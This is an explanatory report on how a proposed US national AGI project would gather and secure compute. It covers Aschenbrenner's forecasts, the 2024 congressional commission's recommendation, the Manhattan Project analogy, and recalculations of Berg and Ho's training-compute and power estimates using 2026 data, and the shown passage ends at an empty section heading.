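# Securing and concentrating compute in plans for a national AGI project

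## What a national AGI project is and why compute is central to it

A national AGI project is a government-led effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across all cognitive work. Such a project would usually bring private AI companies' staff and computing power under public direction. Its advocates want their country, most often the United States, to reach AGI before any rival and then build superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The idea became prominent after *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) predicted a government project by 2027 or 2028 and, later in 2024, a commission of the US Congress recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

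*How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) defines such a project by three features. The US government starts it, it combines private companies' AI resources, and its spending on compute reaches about the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program did at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at roughly 0.4% of GDP and Apollo at roughly 0.8%, equivalent to $122 billion and $244 billion a year in the 2025 economy.

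Spending alone no longer distinguishes a national project. US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking was 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter of 2026, according to *AI data centers*, a page by the research institute Epoch AI. That investment is divided among many competing companies, and no government directs it. A national project would be new because it would bring several companies' compute under one project.

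A large federal AI program is not necessarily a national AGI project. The Genesis Mission, led by the US Department of Energy, applies AI to scientific research. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that federal agencies had committed over $5 billion to it across 278 projects. On its website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, the US government writes that the country is in a race for superintelligence and intends to win. The site lists measures on AI for science, faster data center permits, technology exports and school programs. None of these pools the companies' compute to build AGI.

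### What compute does

Compute is the computing power that trains and runs AI. A trained model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. The computer passes data through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this process across trillions of words of text.

Training compute is measured in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. The AI company xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (a 5 followed by 26 zeros) to train its model Grok 4. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a 2024 iPad Pro would need about 400,000 years to do the same arithmetic.

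Running a finished model is called inference, and a single use takes little compute. Epoch AI estimates that a chatbot's answer takes about 100 trillion operations, so the operations in Grok 4's training run would have been enough for around five trillion answers. But inference for all of a model's users together generally takes many times as much compute as its training did, according to Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*.

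Developers also use their chips for research, running experiments to find out which training methods work before they commit to a large run. A national project would have to divide its compute among all these uses. The division matters more if AI systems can do AI research. Aschenbrenner expects hundreds of millions of copies of an AGI to work on better algorithms, and each copy needs hardware to run on. On that view, a large stock of chips is as useful after the decisive training run as before it.

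### What a cluster consists of

A frontier model needs tens of thousands of AI chips or more, networked to work as one machine. Chips networked like this form a cluster, usually inside one data center but sometimes across several. Most of the chips are GPUs, processors first designed for graphics that do many simple calculations at once. Google and Amazon also make their own AI chips.

During training the chips exchange data constantly, so builders pack them close together. Nvidia's standard rack holds 72 GPUs in a cabinet a little over two meters tall and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. Fans cannot remove that much heat, so liquid runs through metal plates on the chips and passes the heat to water, and large cooling units outside the building release it into the air. The electricity comes from the grid, on-site gas turbines, or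 both, with diesel generators as backup. Epoch AI estimated that one such campus, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, would cost $32 billion and take a few thousand construction workers about two years to build.

Less than half of a data center's electricity reaches the chips, according to Epoch AI. The rest goes to other server parts, switches, storage and cooling, or is lost in transmission and conversion. Published power figures should therefore specify whether they refer to "IT power", the capacity that the computing equipment needs, or to the capacity of the whole facility, which is typically 20 to 50% higher. The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracked in late 2026 had 15.1 gigawatts of IT power and 19.6 gigawatts of total facility capacity. Such sites draw on average only 60 to 80% of their capacity.

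### How FLOP, H100-equivalents and gigawatts fit together

FLOP measures the size of a job. To measure the size of a cluster, analysts count chips, and because chips differ they convert them into H100-equivalents, after Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip that companies adopted in large numbers from 2023. The conversion takes a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic and divides it by the H100's, as Epoch AI explains. (An 8-bit number is a short, imprecise one; AI tolerates imprecision, and short numbers are quicker to process.)

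The H100's own speed follows from a cluster whose total is known. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, give xAI's first Colossus cluster 200,000 chips and 2 × 10²⁰ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, which makes 10¹⁵ per chip. Real training runs fall well short of the peak, and Berg and Ho assume they reach 40% of it. A cluster of 100,000 H100s running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) then performs

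100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Grok 4 used about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and a cluster of that size would take 145 days to perform its 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of training. Training in 8-bit arithmetic would roughly double the FLOP the same chips could perform in that time, so any FLOP figure for a future cluster depends on the precision assumed.

Power and chip counts do not rank sites in the same order, as Epoch AI's estimates for four of the largest show.

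| Site | Compute (H100-equivalents) | IT power | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | about 1,180 |
| Stargate Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 1,019,000 | 824 MW | about 1,240 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 818,000 | 1,037 MW | about 790 |
| Fairwater Atlanta (Microsoft) | 769,000 | 636 MW | about 1,210 |

New Carlisle has the most power but only the third-most compute. Amazon equips its data centers with its own Trainium chips, and by these estimates the site performs about a third less 8-bit arithmetic per megawatt than the other three. The estimates are rough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives an 80% chance that a power figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so Colossus 2 could easily have more power than New Carlisle.

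Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the capital cost of the Colossus 2 site at $35.8 billion. For every million H100-equivalents, that is about $32 billion, and the site needs about 850 megawatts of power. SpaceXAI, which owns the chips, shares the site with Anthropic and the coding-software company Cursor. A site's total compute is therefore the most that any one training run could use there, and often much less is available.

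All of these figures go out of date quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for compute at a single site stood at 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 and has doubled about every seven months, while the record for power has doubled every ten. Compute has grown faster than power because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt.

The H100-equivalent is also an imperfect unit, because it counts arithmetic but not memory or the speed at which chips pass data to one another, both of which affect how much useful work they do. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the unit but warns of this limitation. By Epoch AI's measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) grew 4.6-fold between late 2025 and late 2026, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold. Two countries with equal counts of H100-equivalents may therefore be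 able to run quite different numbers of agents.

### Effective compute and orders of magnitude

More chips are one way to a better model. Better algorithms are another, because they get the same capability out of less arithmetic. Effective compute puts both on one scale:

effective compute = physical compute × gain from better algorithms.

Suppose a lab trains a new model with ten times the FLOP of its last one, using new methods that need only a third of the compute for the same result. Its effective compute has grown 10 × 3 = 30 times. People in the field often measure this growth in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, because they can then add the gains instead of multiplying them. Here, the tenfold increase in FLOP is 1 order of magnitude and the threefold gain from better methods is about 0.5, for a total of about 1.5.

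Aschenbrenner built his forecast on this sum. He estimated that physical compute in frontier training grows by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year and that better algorithms add about the same, so effective compute grows roughly tenfold each year. The figure for algorithms is less certain because it rests on public estimates for image recognition and language models. The language model estimates have wide error bars, and the leading labs had already stopped publishing their methods when he wrote. The sum excludes a class of improvements he called "unhobbling", such as giving a model tools or letting it reason step by step before it answers.

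The same arithmetic applies to a race between states. If country A has ten times as many chips as country B and its methods are three times as efficient, A has thirty times as much effective compute. If B steals A's methods or finds them independently, A's advantage drops to tenfold. If B copies the weights of A's best model, A is ahead only in how many copies it can run and how soon it can train the next model.

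### Why states treat compute as a lever

Chips are much harder to copy than methods or weights. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. Large clusters are detectable because they need big buildings and a great deal of power. Access is excludable because whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, and a chip occupied by one user is unavailable to anyone else. Unlike talent, chips can also be counted.

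The last property in their account is a supply chain with very few firms. When they wrote, Nvidia designed over 90% of data-center GPUs, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and TSMC depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML made. Competition in chip design has grown since, but there are still few major vendors. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from January 2026, covers five: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei.

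Unlike compute, knowledge is easy to copy. Once someone publishes or steals an algorithm, anyone can reproduce it at almost no cost. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Model weights are expensive to produce, but once stolen they are about as easy to pass on as any other file.

A country would find it hard to build a large AI data center in secret. Satellites can pick out the cooling equipment beside it, and thousands of workers from many firms know what they are building. Epoch AI therefore considers the Manhattan Project a somewhat poor analogy, because a rival would know roughly where the clusters were and how big they were, even if it knew little about the work inside.

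A government can cap compute, for example by agreeing with other states to limit the size of clusters, so that AI advances more slowly everywhere and there is more time to make it safe. Or it can accumulate compute and keep it from others so that its own side gets ahead. Sastry and colleagues discuss slower progress, physical caps and a joint "megaproject" that would pool compute among several parties, without endorsing any of them. Plans for a national AGI project involve accumulating compute for one country.

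In those plans the strategy has seven parts. The government must gather compute, which mostly means compute that companies own. Companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025 in the dataset of Pilz and colleagues. The government must also fund new clusters or get investors to do so, find gigawatts of electricity for them, and decide whether all of them must be on its own soil. It must secure the clusters, and above all the model weights and algorithmic secrets (unpublished training methods), because a thief who has these needs far fewer chips. It must use export controls to deny rivals advanced chips and the machines that make them. Finally, it must turn the resulting compute advantage into a lead, which is the time a rival would need to reach the leader's current capability. Building clusters at home and denying chips to rivals both raise the compute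 ratio, which is one side's usable compute divided by the other's. A ratio of ten to one could mean a lead of several years or of a few months, depending on how fast methods spread and how much capability each further tenfold increase in compute adds.

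## The 2024 calls for a Manhattan Project for AGI

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who later founded an investment fund, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Five months later the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made an AGI program its top recommendation. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to set up and secure such a program, cites both calls. According to the study, people in Silicon Valley had discussed the idea for years before the essay brought it into the mainstream.

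### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument starts with a forecast that AGI could arrive by 2027. Aschenbrenner likened GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a smart high-school student. He expected effective compute to grow another 100,000-fold over four years, though his rough figure of tenfold growth a year would give 10,000-fold. A second jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 would then produce a model able to do the work of an AI researcher.

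Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that this forecast rests on assumptions that need closer scrutiny. A later arrival of AGI would postpone the rest of the argument but not refute it, because the remaining steps depend much more on what AGI can do than on when it arrives.

Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to follow quickly once AI can do AI research, because its many copies would make a decade of algorithmic progress, at least five orders of magnitude, in about a year.

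He then argues that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. He cites the 1991 Gulf War, in which the US-led coalition was technologically 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq. The two sides had similar numbers of troops and tanks, yet the ground war lasted 100 hours, and the coalition lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost 3,000 or more. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, because AI would do decades of military research in that time. The leader might even be able to find a rival's nuclear submarines and disable its deterrent.

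This is the most speculative step. The coalition in 1991 had already built its weapons and trained with them, whereas a country with the best AI model would still have to turn it into military power. Aschenbrenner concedes that unknown obstacles could slow this down, but argues that superhuman hacking might cripple an enemy's forces before the leading country had built anything new, so a lead of a few months could be enough.

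Aschenbrenner used the threat of espionage to argue that a private company could not hold the lead, so a government project was needed. He thought the algorithms of Western labs might soon give them as much of an advantage as a cluster 10 or even 100 times bigger, but that China could easily steal them. He wrote that the essential methods could be passed on in a one-hour call. Thieves who took the weights of an automated AI researcher would not even need to train their own.

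He thinks a private company probably cannot protect itself against the full effort of Chinese intelligence. It would need help from US intelligence agencies, strict vetting and constant monitoring of its researchers, and state protection for its data centers. *America's Superintelligence Project* goes further and asserts that China has almost certainly already penetrated every leading American lab.

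Aschenbrenner thinks the need for security is almost enough by itself to require a government project. But that need is a more direct argument for government help with security than for merging AI companies, because the same agencies could vet staff and guard sites at several competing companies.

His case for a single project therefore depends on two further reasons, command and safety. He does not want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to control something as powerful as a nuclear arsenal, and he trusts the courts, laws and military norms that already constrain the government. He also worries that competing companies might race through the most dangerous period, whereas a project two years ahead of China could stop for six months to make its systems safe. A lead of only two months would be too short for such a pause. He expects regulation to be too slow for this period, and he argues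 that a treaty would be unstable because a country that secretly broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months.

He concludes from these premises that the United States will have a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expects it to resemble the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing or Lockheed Martin more than outright nationalization. AI labs and cloud companies would form a joint venture with the government, the labs would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location.

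He expects the government to act slowly at first and then suddenly, a pattern he takes from history. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials set up a committee on uranium but gave the physicist Enrico Fermi only $6,000 for his research. The full effort to build a bomb began in December 1941. In 2020, Congress went from inaction on Covid to spending more than 10% of GDP within weeks.

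In the chapter *IV. The Project* of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner writes that his "main claim is not normative, but descriptive". But the same chapter calls the project the only sane option and argues that an earlier start would be better. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* reads him as both calling for a Manhattan Project and expecting one. Whether a project appears by the end of 2028 will show whether his forecast was right, but not whether the project is a good idea.

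### What the commission asked for

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) recommends that Congress set up and fund a program modeled on the Manhattan Project and "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This is the first of the report's 32 recommendations. Congress created the commission in 2000 to monitor what trade with China means for national security, and all 12 of its members voted to approve the report.

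The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as humans in all cognitive domains, which "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". (MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, quoted this with "usurp" instead of "surpass".) The definition does not distinguish AGI from superintelligence. A system could match people in every domain without beating the best of them at anything, and the wording leaves it unclear whether such a system would meet the program's goal.

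The commission asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and the money to pay for them. It also asked Congress to have the secretary of defense assign a "DX rating" to items that AI developers need, so that the project would receive national priority. The commission set no budget, compute target, site, security standard or deadline, and named no agency to run the program.

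Its own findings gave little sign of an emergency. They put the United States ahead in advanced chips, total compute and AI models. They described Chinese work on AI for economic growth and the military, but no Chinese program to build AGI.

The urgency came from a concern that China could turn out to be further ahead than anyone thought. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that he had urged his colleagues to assume this was possible and not wait for intelligence agencies to report it. The worry is reasonable for a technology that changes quickly, but it also makes the case for a race almost impossible to refute, because a lack of signs that China is racing no longer counts against it.

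Axios also asked Kuiken about the danger of people losing control of AGI. He acknowledged risks and said he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government. That answer assumes that whoever builds AGI will control it, which was the point in question.

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner and at the time an adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, promoted the idea in the press. He told Reuters that the first countries to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power. Helberg had given an opening statement at the commission's February hearing, *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024), four months before Aschenbrenner's essay.

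The recommendation surprised specialists. The policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, which described the commission as well respected in Washington, reported that the AI recommendation set off every AI policy researcher's phone at once and that little else in the long report stood out.

### How the two calls treat compute

Only Aschenbrenner describes the clusters, and nearly everything specific in the compute strategy comes from him.

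| | Aschenbrenner | The commission |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A trillion-dollar cluster needing about 100 gigawatts | Not given |
| Funding | Trillions of dollars, partly from Congress | Funding for contracts, with no amount |
| Companies | Labs merge and join cloud providers and the government in one venture | The government signs contracts with leading companies |
| Location | The United States | Not given |
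| Security | Vetted and monitored staff, secure workplaces, guarded data centers | Not given |
| Allies | Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO countries contribute resources | Not part of the request |
| Date | Under way by 2027 or 2028 | Not given |

Aschenbrenner wants the project to use every GPU it can find, and he opposes building clusters in "dictatorships that offer easy money". The commission's request would fit that plan, but also a much looser program in which several companies kept their own clusters and competed for contracts. Kuiken told Axios that the commission had more or less left such questions to the executive branch.

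Elsewhere in its report, the commission warned that Chinese users could reach advanced chips outside China through cloud services. In a separate recommendation, it asked for more staff to enforce export controls and a task force on limiting China's access to advanced technology. A program that followed all of this advice would accumulate compute at home and deny it to China, as Aschenbrenner proposes, but the commission never said how large an advantage it wanted.

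### The nuclear analogy

Much of the argument depends on the name "Manhattan Project", which suggests a weapon, a single winner and a government in charge. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) writes that the comparison of AI with nuclear weapons has prevailed over dozens of other analogies and is misdirecting policy. She wants the US government to have the time and room to deal with the many threats from advanced AI.

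Gibbons finds the analogy useful on one point, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. The US president alone can order a nuclear launch, and the heads of a few companies decide whether to release powerful models. Aschenbrenner uses the same comparison to argue that the government should take charge. But Gibbons points out that most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority over nuclear weapons, and that members of Congress have proposed limiting it. Moving control of AGI from a chief executive to a president would therefore only partly solve the problem of concentrated power. Aschenbrenner acknowledges this problem and suggests that the Senate confirm the project's key officials.

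The analogy is weaker on how the harm happens. A nuclear weapon kills directly when a leader orders its use. Gibbons observes that the harm from AI would mostly come later, when people misuse a model that a company has released. Nuclear technology has no equivalent to the public release of a general-purpose capability that users can keep improving. A secret project would avoid that danger as long as it released nothing. However, Aschenbrenner expects companies to develop civilian uses once the initial peril has passed, which would raise the question of release again.

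The Manhattan Project also had a clear endpoint, a bomb that exploded, but neither of the 2024 calls proposes a test for whether the project has acquired AGI. A national AGI project would also be harder to hide. Even the vice president did not know about the Manhattan Project, as Aschenbrenner notes, whereas satellites can find large AI data centers. Finally, a national AGI project would take over work that private firms are already doing, while no companies were developing atomic bombs to sell in 1941.

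Defenders of the comparison say its critics misunderstand it. Kuiken told Axios that both the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program worked through contracts with industry, and that an AGI program would too. Aschenbrenner cites Boeing, which built the B-29 bomber for the military in a program that cost more than the Manhattan Project, and later used what it learned to make passenger jets.

This makes the proposal more practical but weakens the nuclear parallel. Private firms may make components for nuclear weapons, but the US government never lets them possess a finished one. An AI company working under a government contract would hold the finished product if it kept its models' weights. Aschenbrenner calls his version "unprecedentedly privatized" for a weapon of mass destruction.

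### Whether a government project is inevitable

Aschenbrenner calls a government project inevitable and leaves open when it will start, which allies will join and whether it will be competent. Some early readers of his essay disagreed, pointing out that explosives, steel, computing and the internet all had military uses, and that governments took a strong interest in them without launching a Manhattan Project for each.

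The government could also exert lighter control over a company by offering help with network security in exchange for a say in its decisions, or by threatening harsh consequences if it ignored official advice. Neither approach would require the companies to merge or pool their chips.

The government might also act too late. If the first system to alarm officials can already do AI research, and many other firms own enough chips to build something similar, taking over the leading company might gain the government a year before everyone else caught up. The government would have a better chance if AI could do many ordinary jobs for several years before it could do AI research, because officials would have time to bring most of the world's large clusters under control.

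The defenders answer that advanced AI requires making chips and assembling them into a cluster that costs on the order of $100 billion, a step that a government could keep from its rivals. Electricity and the internet had no such step. On this view, chips are to AGI what uranium enrichment is to a bomb. A government that accepts this will want to guard both the clusters and the weights, since a rival with stolen weights could skip that step.

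That is a good reason to expect governments to become involved, but a weaker reason to expect one merged project. It also holds only while AGI needs a cluster that few can afford. If better algorithms lowered the cost enough, the analogy with uranium enrichment would fail.

Aschenbrenner's prediction is also somewhat loose. He expects "some form of government AGI project" and allows that it might be nominally private. A close security partnership between intelligence agencies and a few separate companies might therefore count, even though it would not combine their compute.

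### Where the calls stand in late 2026

The commission has published two annual reports since its AGI recommendation. In 2025 it asked Congress for another broad technology initiative, this time centered on quantum technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025).

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on November 18, has a chapter on China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from chips to models. Kuiken is now the commission's vice chair. Yet Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of the report's 30 recommendations, mentions no AGI project and describes only narrower AI proposals. One would require independent security assessments before organizations used Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download,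 for sensitive purposes such as critical infrastructure.

The commission also proposed that companies exporting advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale did not use up manufacturing capacity the United States needed. This covers capacity for advanced wafers, high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins chips together. The commission still sought to secure a larger share of the world's compute for the United States, but through rules for private sellers.

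The US government's language has moved closer to the 2024 calls than its policy has. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2", as Gibbons recounts. The government writes on the site *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* that whoever builds the largest superintelligence "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain the economic and security benefits. Of the measures on the site, faster permits for US data centers fit Aschenbrenner's plan, but exports of American chips to allies fit less well with his wish to gather every available GPU for one project at home.

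By early December 2026, the US government had not announced the kind of project Aschenbrenner predicted. The New Atlantis saw Stargate, OpenAI's data center venture, as a step toward one. Stargate's planned investment of about $100 billion a year was roughly the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project's spending at its peak. But companies and their investors lead Stargate. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) treated a project under direct government control as a scenario and noted that AI development was mainly private, with minimal oversight.

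Aschenbrenner expected the mood in Washington to turn somber around 2026 or 2027, and officials to start asking whether they needed an AGI Manhattan Project. His forecast still has two years left. Alarm did grow in 2026, though much of it came from the industry. In *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, Baird (2026) reports that the leaders of the main AI companies were calling for a slowdown and for regulation, while Congress and the president were far from agreeing on what the government should do. Baird wants to keep America's lead in AI, but she proposes independent reviewers inside the companies and a new bipartisan commission to work out the government's role.

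## How much compute a national project could gather

Aschenbrenner's forecast is the only compute target in the 2024 calls for a national project. In July 2025, Berg and Ho made the most detailed estimate of what a US project could assemble. Evidence from 2026 suggests that such a project would gain a lot by merging the compute that companies already have, and much less by spending more money.

### Aschenbrenner's table of training clusters

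In the *Situational Awareness* chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, Aschenbrenner projected the size of the largest training cluster up to 2030. For comparison, the last column below shows the largest single site in Epoch AI's data.

| Year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Largest known site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 MW | |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 MW | 100,000 (Colossus 1, September 2024) |
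| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 GW | 1.475 million (Colossus 2, November 2026) |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 GW | 3.7 million (Meta's Hyperion, projected for January 2028) |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 GW | |

The 2022 row describes the cluster that trained GPT-4, which by public estimates had about 25,000 A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100. One H100 does the work of two or three A100s. Starting from that cluster, Aschenbrenner extends a trend of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, which multiplies compute by 3.2 each year and by ten every two years.

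His cost column starts from an H100 price of $25,000, doubled to cover the building, power, cooling and networking. The 2030 cluster would cost $5 trillion at that price. He lowers this to closer to $1 trillion by assuming that a dollar buys about 35% more computing power each year. He allows one kilowatt of power per H100-equivalent throughout, so the power column grows as fast as the chip column. The 2030 cluster would need more than 20% of current US electricity production.

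The 2026 row of Aschenbrenner's forecast was accurate. By late November, Epoch AI put Colossus 2 at 1.475 million H100-equivalents and 1,246 megawatts of IT power, about a third more than earlier in the month. Its cost was also in the tens of billions of dollars. However, Aschenbrenner was forecasting training clusters, and SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with others.

His growth rate has held up too. A record that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, almost exactly his trend. Power has grown more slowly than he assumed, with the record rising only 2.3-fold a year. Pilz and colleagues found that AI supercomputers performed 1.34 times as much computation per watt each year. They extrapolated to a leading machine in June 2030 that needs 9 gigawatts and $200 billion of hardware, less than a tenth of Aschenbrenner's power and at most a fifth of his cost. (Their machine has 2 million chips,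 but a chip made in 2030 should do the work of many H100s.)

The 2028 row is more doubtful. The largest site under construction in Epoch AI's data, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 megawatts in 2028, less than a quarter of the 10 gigawatts in the table. Companies can build a large site in under two years, so one started in 2027 could still be ready by the end of 2028. If the seven-month doubling continued, the record would pass 10 million H100-equivalents in mid-2028.

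Total spending is ahead of Aschenbrenner's forecast. He expected about $500 billion of AI investment worldwide in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that AI capital spending was already approaching an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026.

### The estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Berg and Ho ask how large a training run a US project could carry out by the end of 2027. They assume the project spends the Apollo program's peak share of GDP (0.8%, or $244 billion a year) for three years. Aschenbrenner gives 0.4% as the peak for both Apollo and the Manhattan Project. Using his figure would halve the estimated compute.

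Berg and Ho reserve 20% of the money for costs other than hardware, which leaves $195 billion a year. They take the H100's price-performance as 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations per second for each dollar, in 16-bit arithmetic. That implies about $45,000 per H100. They also assume that a dollar buys 30% more each year, so three years of spending buy 1 + 1.3 + 1.69 = 3.99 times as much as the first year alone:

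$195 billion × 3.99 × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ ≈ 1.7 × 10²² operations per second.

This is the equivalent of about 17 million H100s. The project runs all of them for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, at 40% of their peak speed. A final factor of two reflects the higher speed of 8-bit arithmetic:

1.7 × 10²² × 8,640,000 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Berg and Ho's second calculation starts from the chips that American companies were already buying. They multiply Nvidia's data center revenue for 2023 and 2024 by the US share of the world's AI compute and depreciate the hardware over four years. This gives an estimate of $99 billion worth of AI hardware in the United States in mid-2025, and projected revenue adds about $230 billion a year. They put the total at 27 million H100-equivalents, which could perform 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a 100-day run.

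Their headline figure is neither of these results but 2 × 10²⁹, and they do not explain how they arrived at it. It lies between the two. It is also what the 27 million chips would produce under the assumptions of the first calculation:

27 million × 10¹⁵ × 8,640,000 × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

To reach 3 × 10²⁹ in 100 days, the same chips would have to run at 64% of their peak, well above the 40% assumed elsewhere. Of the three figures, the headline 2 × 10²⁹ is therefore the most consistent with 27 million chips. It also matches Berg and Ho's comparisons, being about 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4 and 500 times that of xAI's Grok 3. A run of 1.2 × 10²⁹ would use only about 5,700 times the compute of GPT-4. The spread matters little for a forecast this rough, because the highest figure is just 2.5 times the lowest and frontier training compute has been growing faster than that each year.

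The first calculation shows what an Apollo-sized budget could buy, and the second shows that American companies were on course to spend about that much anyway. If the government's $244 billion paid for the same chips that companies would have bought, the country would have no more compute than it would without the project, and the project's advantage would come entirely from putting that compute in one place.

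### The estimate with 2026 data

Companies have since spent more than Berg and Ho projected. Nvidia reported $107.6 billion of data center revenue for the quarter ending October 25, 2026, an annual rate of $430 billion. If US buyers account for 70% of that, they are spending about $300 billion a year on Nvidia hardware alone, compared with the projected average of $230 billion. Nvidia expected total revenue of about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

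The stock of chips has grown just as quickly. Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had delivered about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025. The growth in spending suggested that the stock would double or triple in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* attributes over 70% of the world's AI compute to five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. If their share has not changed, they will own about 28 to 42 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Berg and Ho did not expect a US project to have 27 million until the end of 2027. But some of the companies' chips are abroad, and some of the newest are not yet running.

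AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* expected the world's compute to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. If the United States held 70% of that total, a project would need about two-fifths of the country's compute to have 27 million H100-equivalents. The number of chips implied by the estimate of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP now looks moderate, but a single training run of that size still looks ambitious, mainly because of the power required.

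### Whether power would limit the run

Berg and Ho calculate that 27 million H100-equivalents would need 7.4 gigawatts, and conclude that power would probably not limit the project before chip supply did. The 7.4-gigawatt figure is too low because of one factor in their notes.

They start from a server with eight H100s, which draws 10,200 watts, or 1,275 watts per chip. At that rate 27 million chips would need 34.4 gigawatts, and a further 10% for cooling and other overhead brings the total to 37.9. They assume that new hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year, which roughly halves the total because most of the chips would be recent. They then multiply by 0.4 for utilization:

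- with the utilization factor, 7.4 gigawatts
- without it, 7.4 ÷ 0.4 = 18.5 gigawatts

The factor of 0.4 means that chips complete 40% of the arithmetic they could do in theory, so it applies to the FLOP calculation and not to power. Chips still draw electricity while waiting for data, and the site needs enough capacity for when all of them are busy. At the usual 60 to 80% of capacity, an 18.5-gigawatt site would draw about 11 to 15 gigawatts on average.

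Real sites support the higher figure. Divided among 27 million H100-equivalents, 7.4 gigawatts is 274 watts each, including cooling. Stargate Abilene, one of the most efficient large sites, needs about 810 watts per H100-equivalent for the computing equipment alone. At that rate, 27 million would need 22 gigawatts before cooling. The chips of 2027 should be more efficient, but probably not three times as efficient.

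The correction undermines Berg and Ho's conclusion for a run at one site. They concluded that there would be enough power because developers planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027, and they cited past cases of about 10 gigawatts of generation in a very small area. Neither figure meets the corrected requirement of 18.5 gigawatts. A single site would need almost as much power as the 99 large data centers that Epoch AI tracked in late November 2026, which had a combined capacity of 20.4 gigawatts.

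Generating equipment would still cost far less than the chips. Berg and Ho allow about $8 billion for 7.4 gigawatts, which would rise to roughly $20 billion. The difficulty would be getting so much gas and grid capacity to one place by 2027.

Berg and Ho assumed a single site because it is the hardest case for power. If the project could train one model across many sites, it could use the power those sites already have. Otherwise, the largest site would limit its compute. Under their other assumptions, the 3.7 million H100-equivalents projected for Meta's Hyperion at the start of 2028 could perform 2.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, about an eighth of the headline figure. Colossus 2 at its November 2026 size could perform about 1 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 20 times the training compute of Grok 4.

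### New money and consolidation

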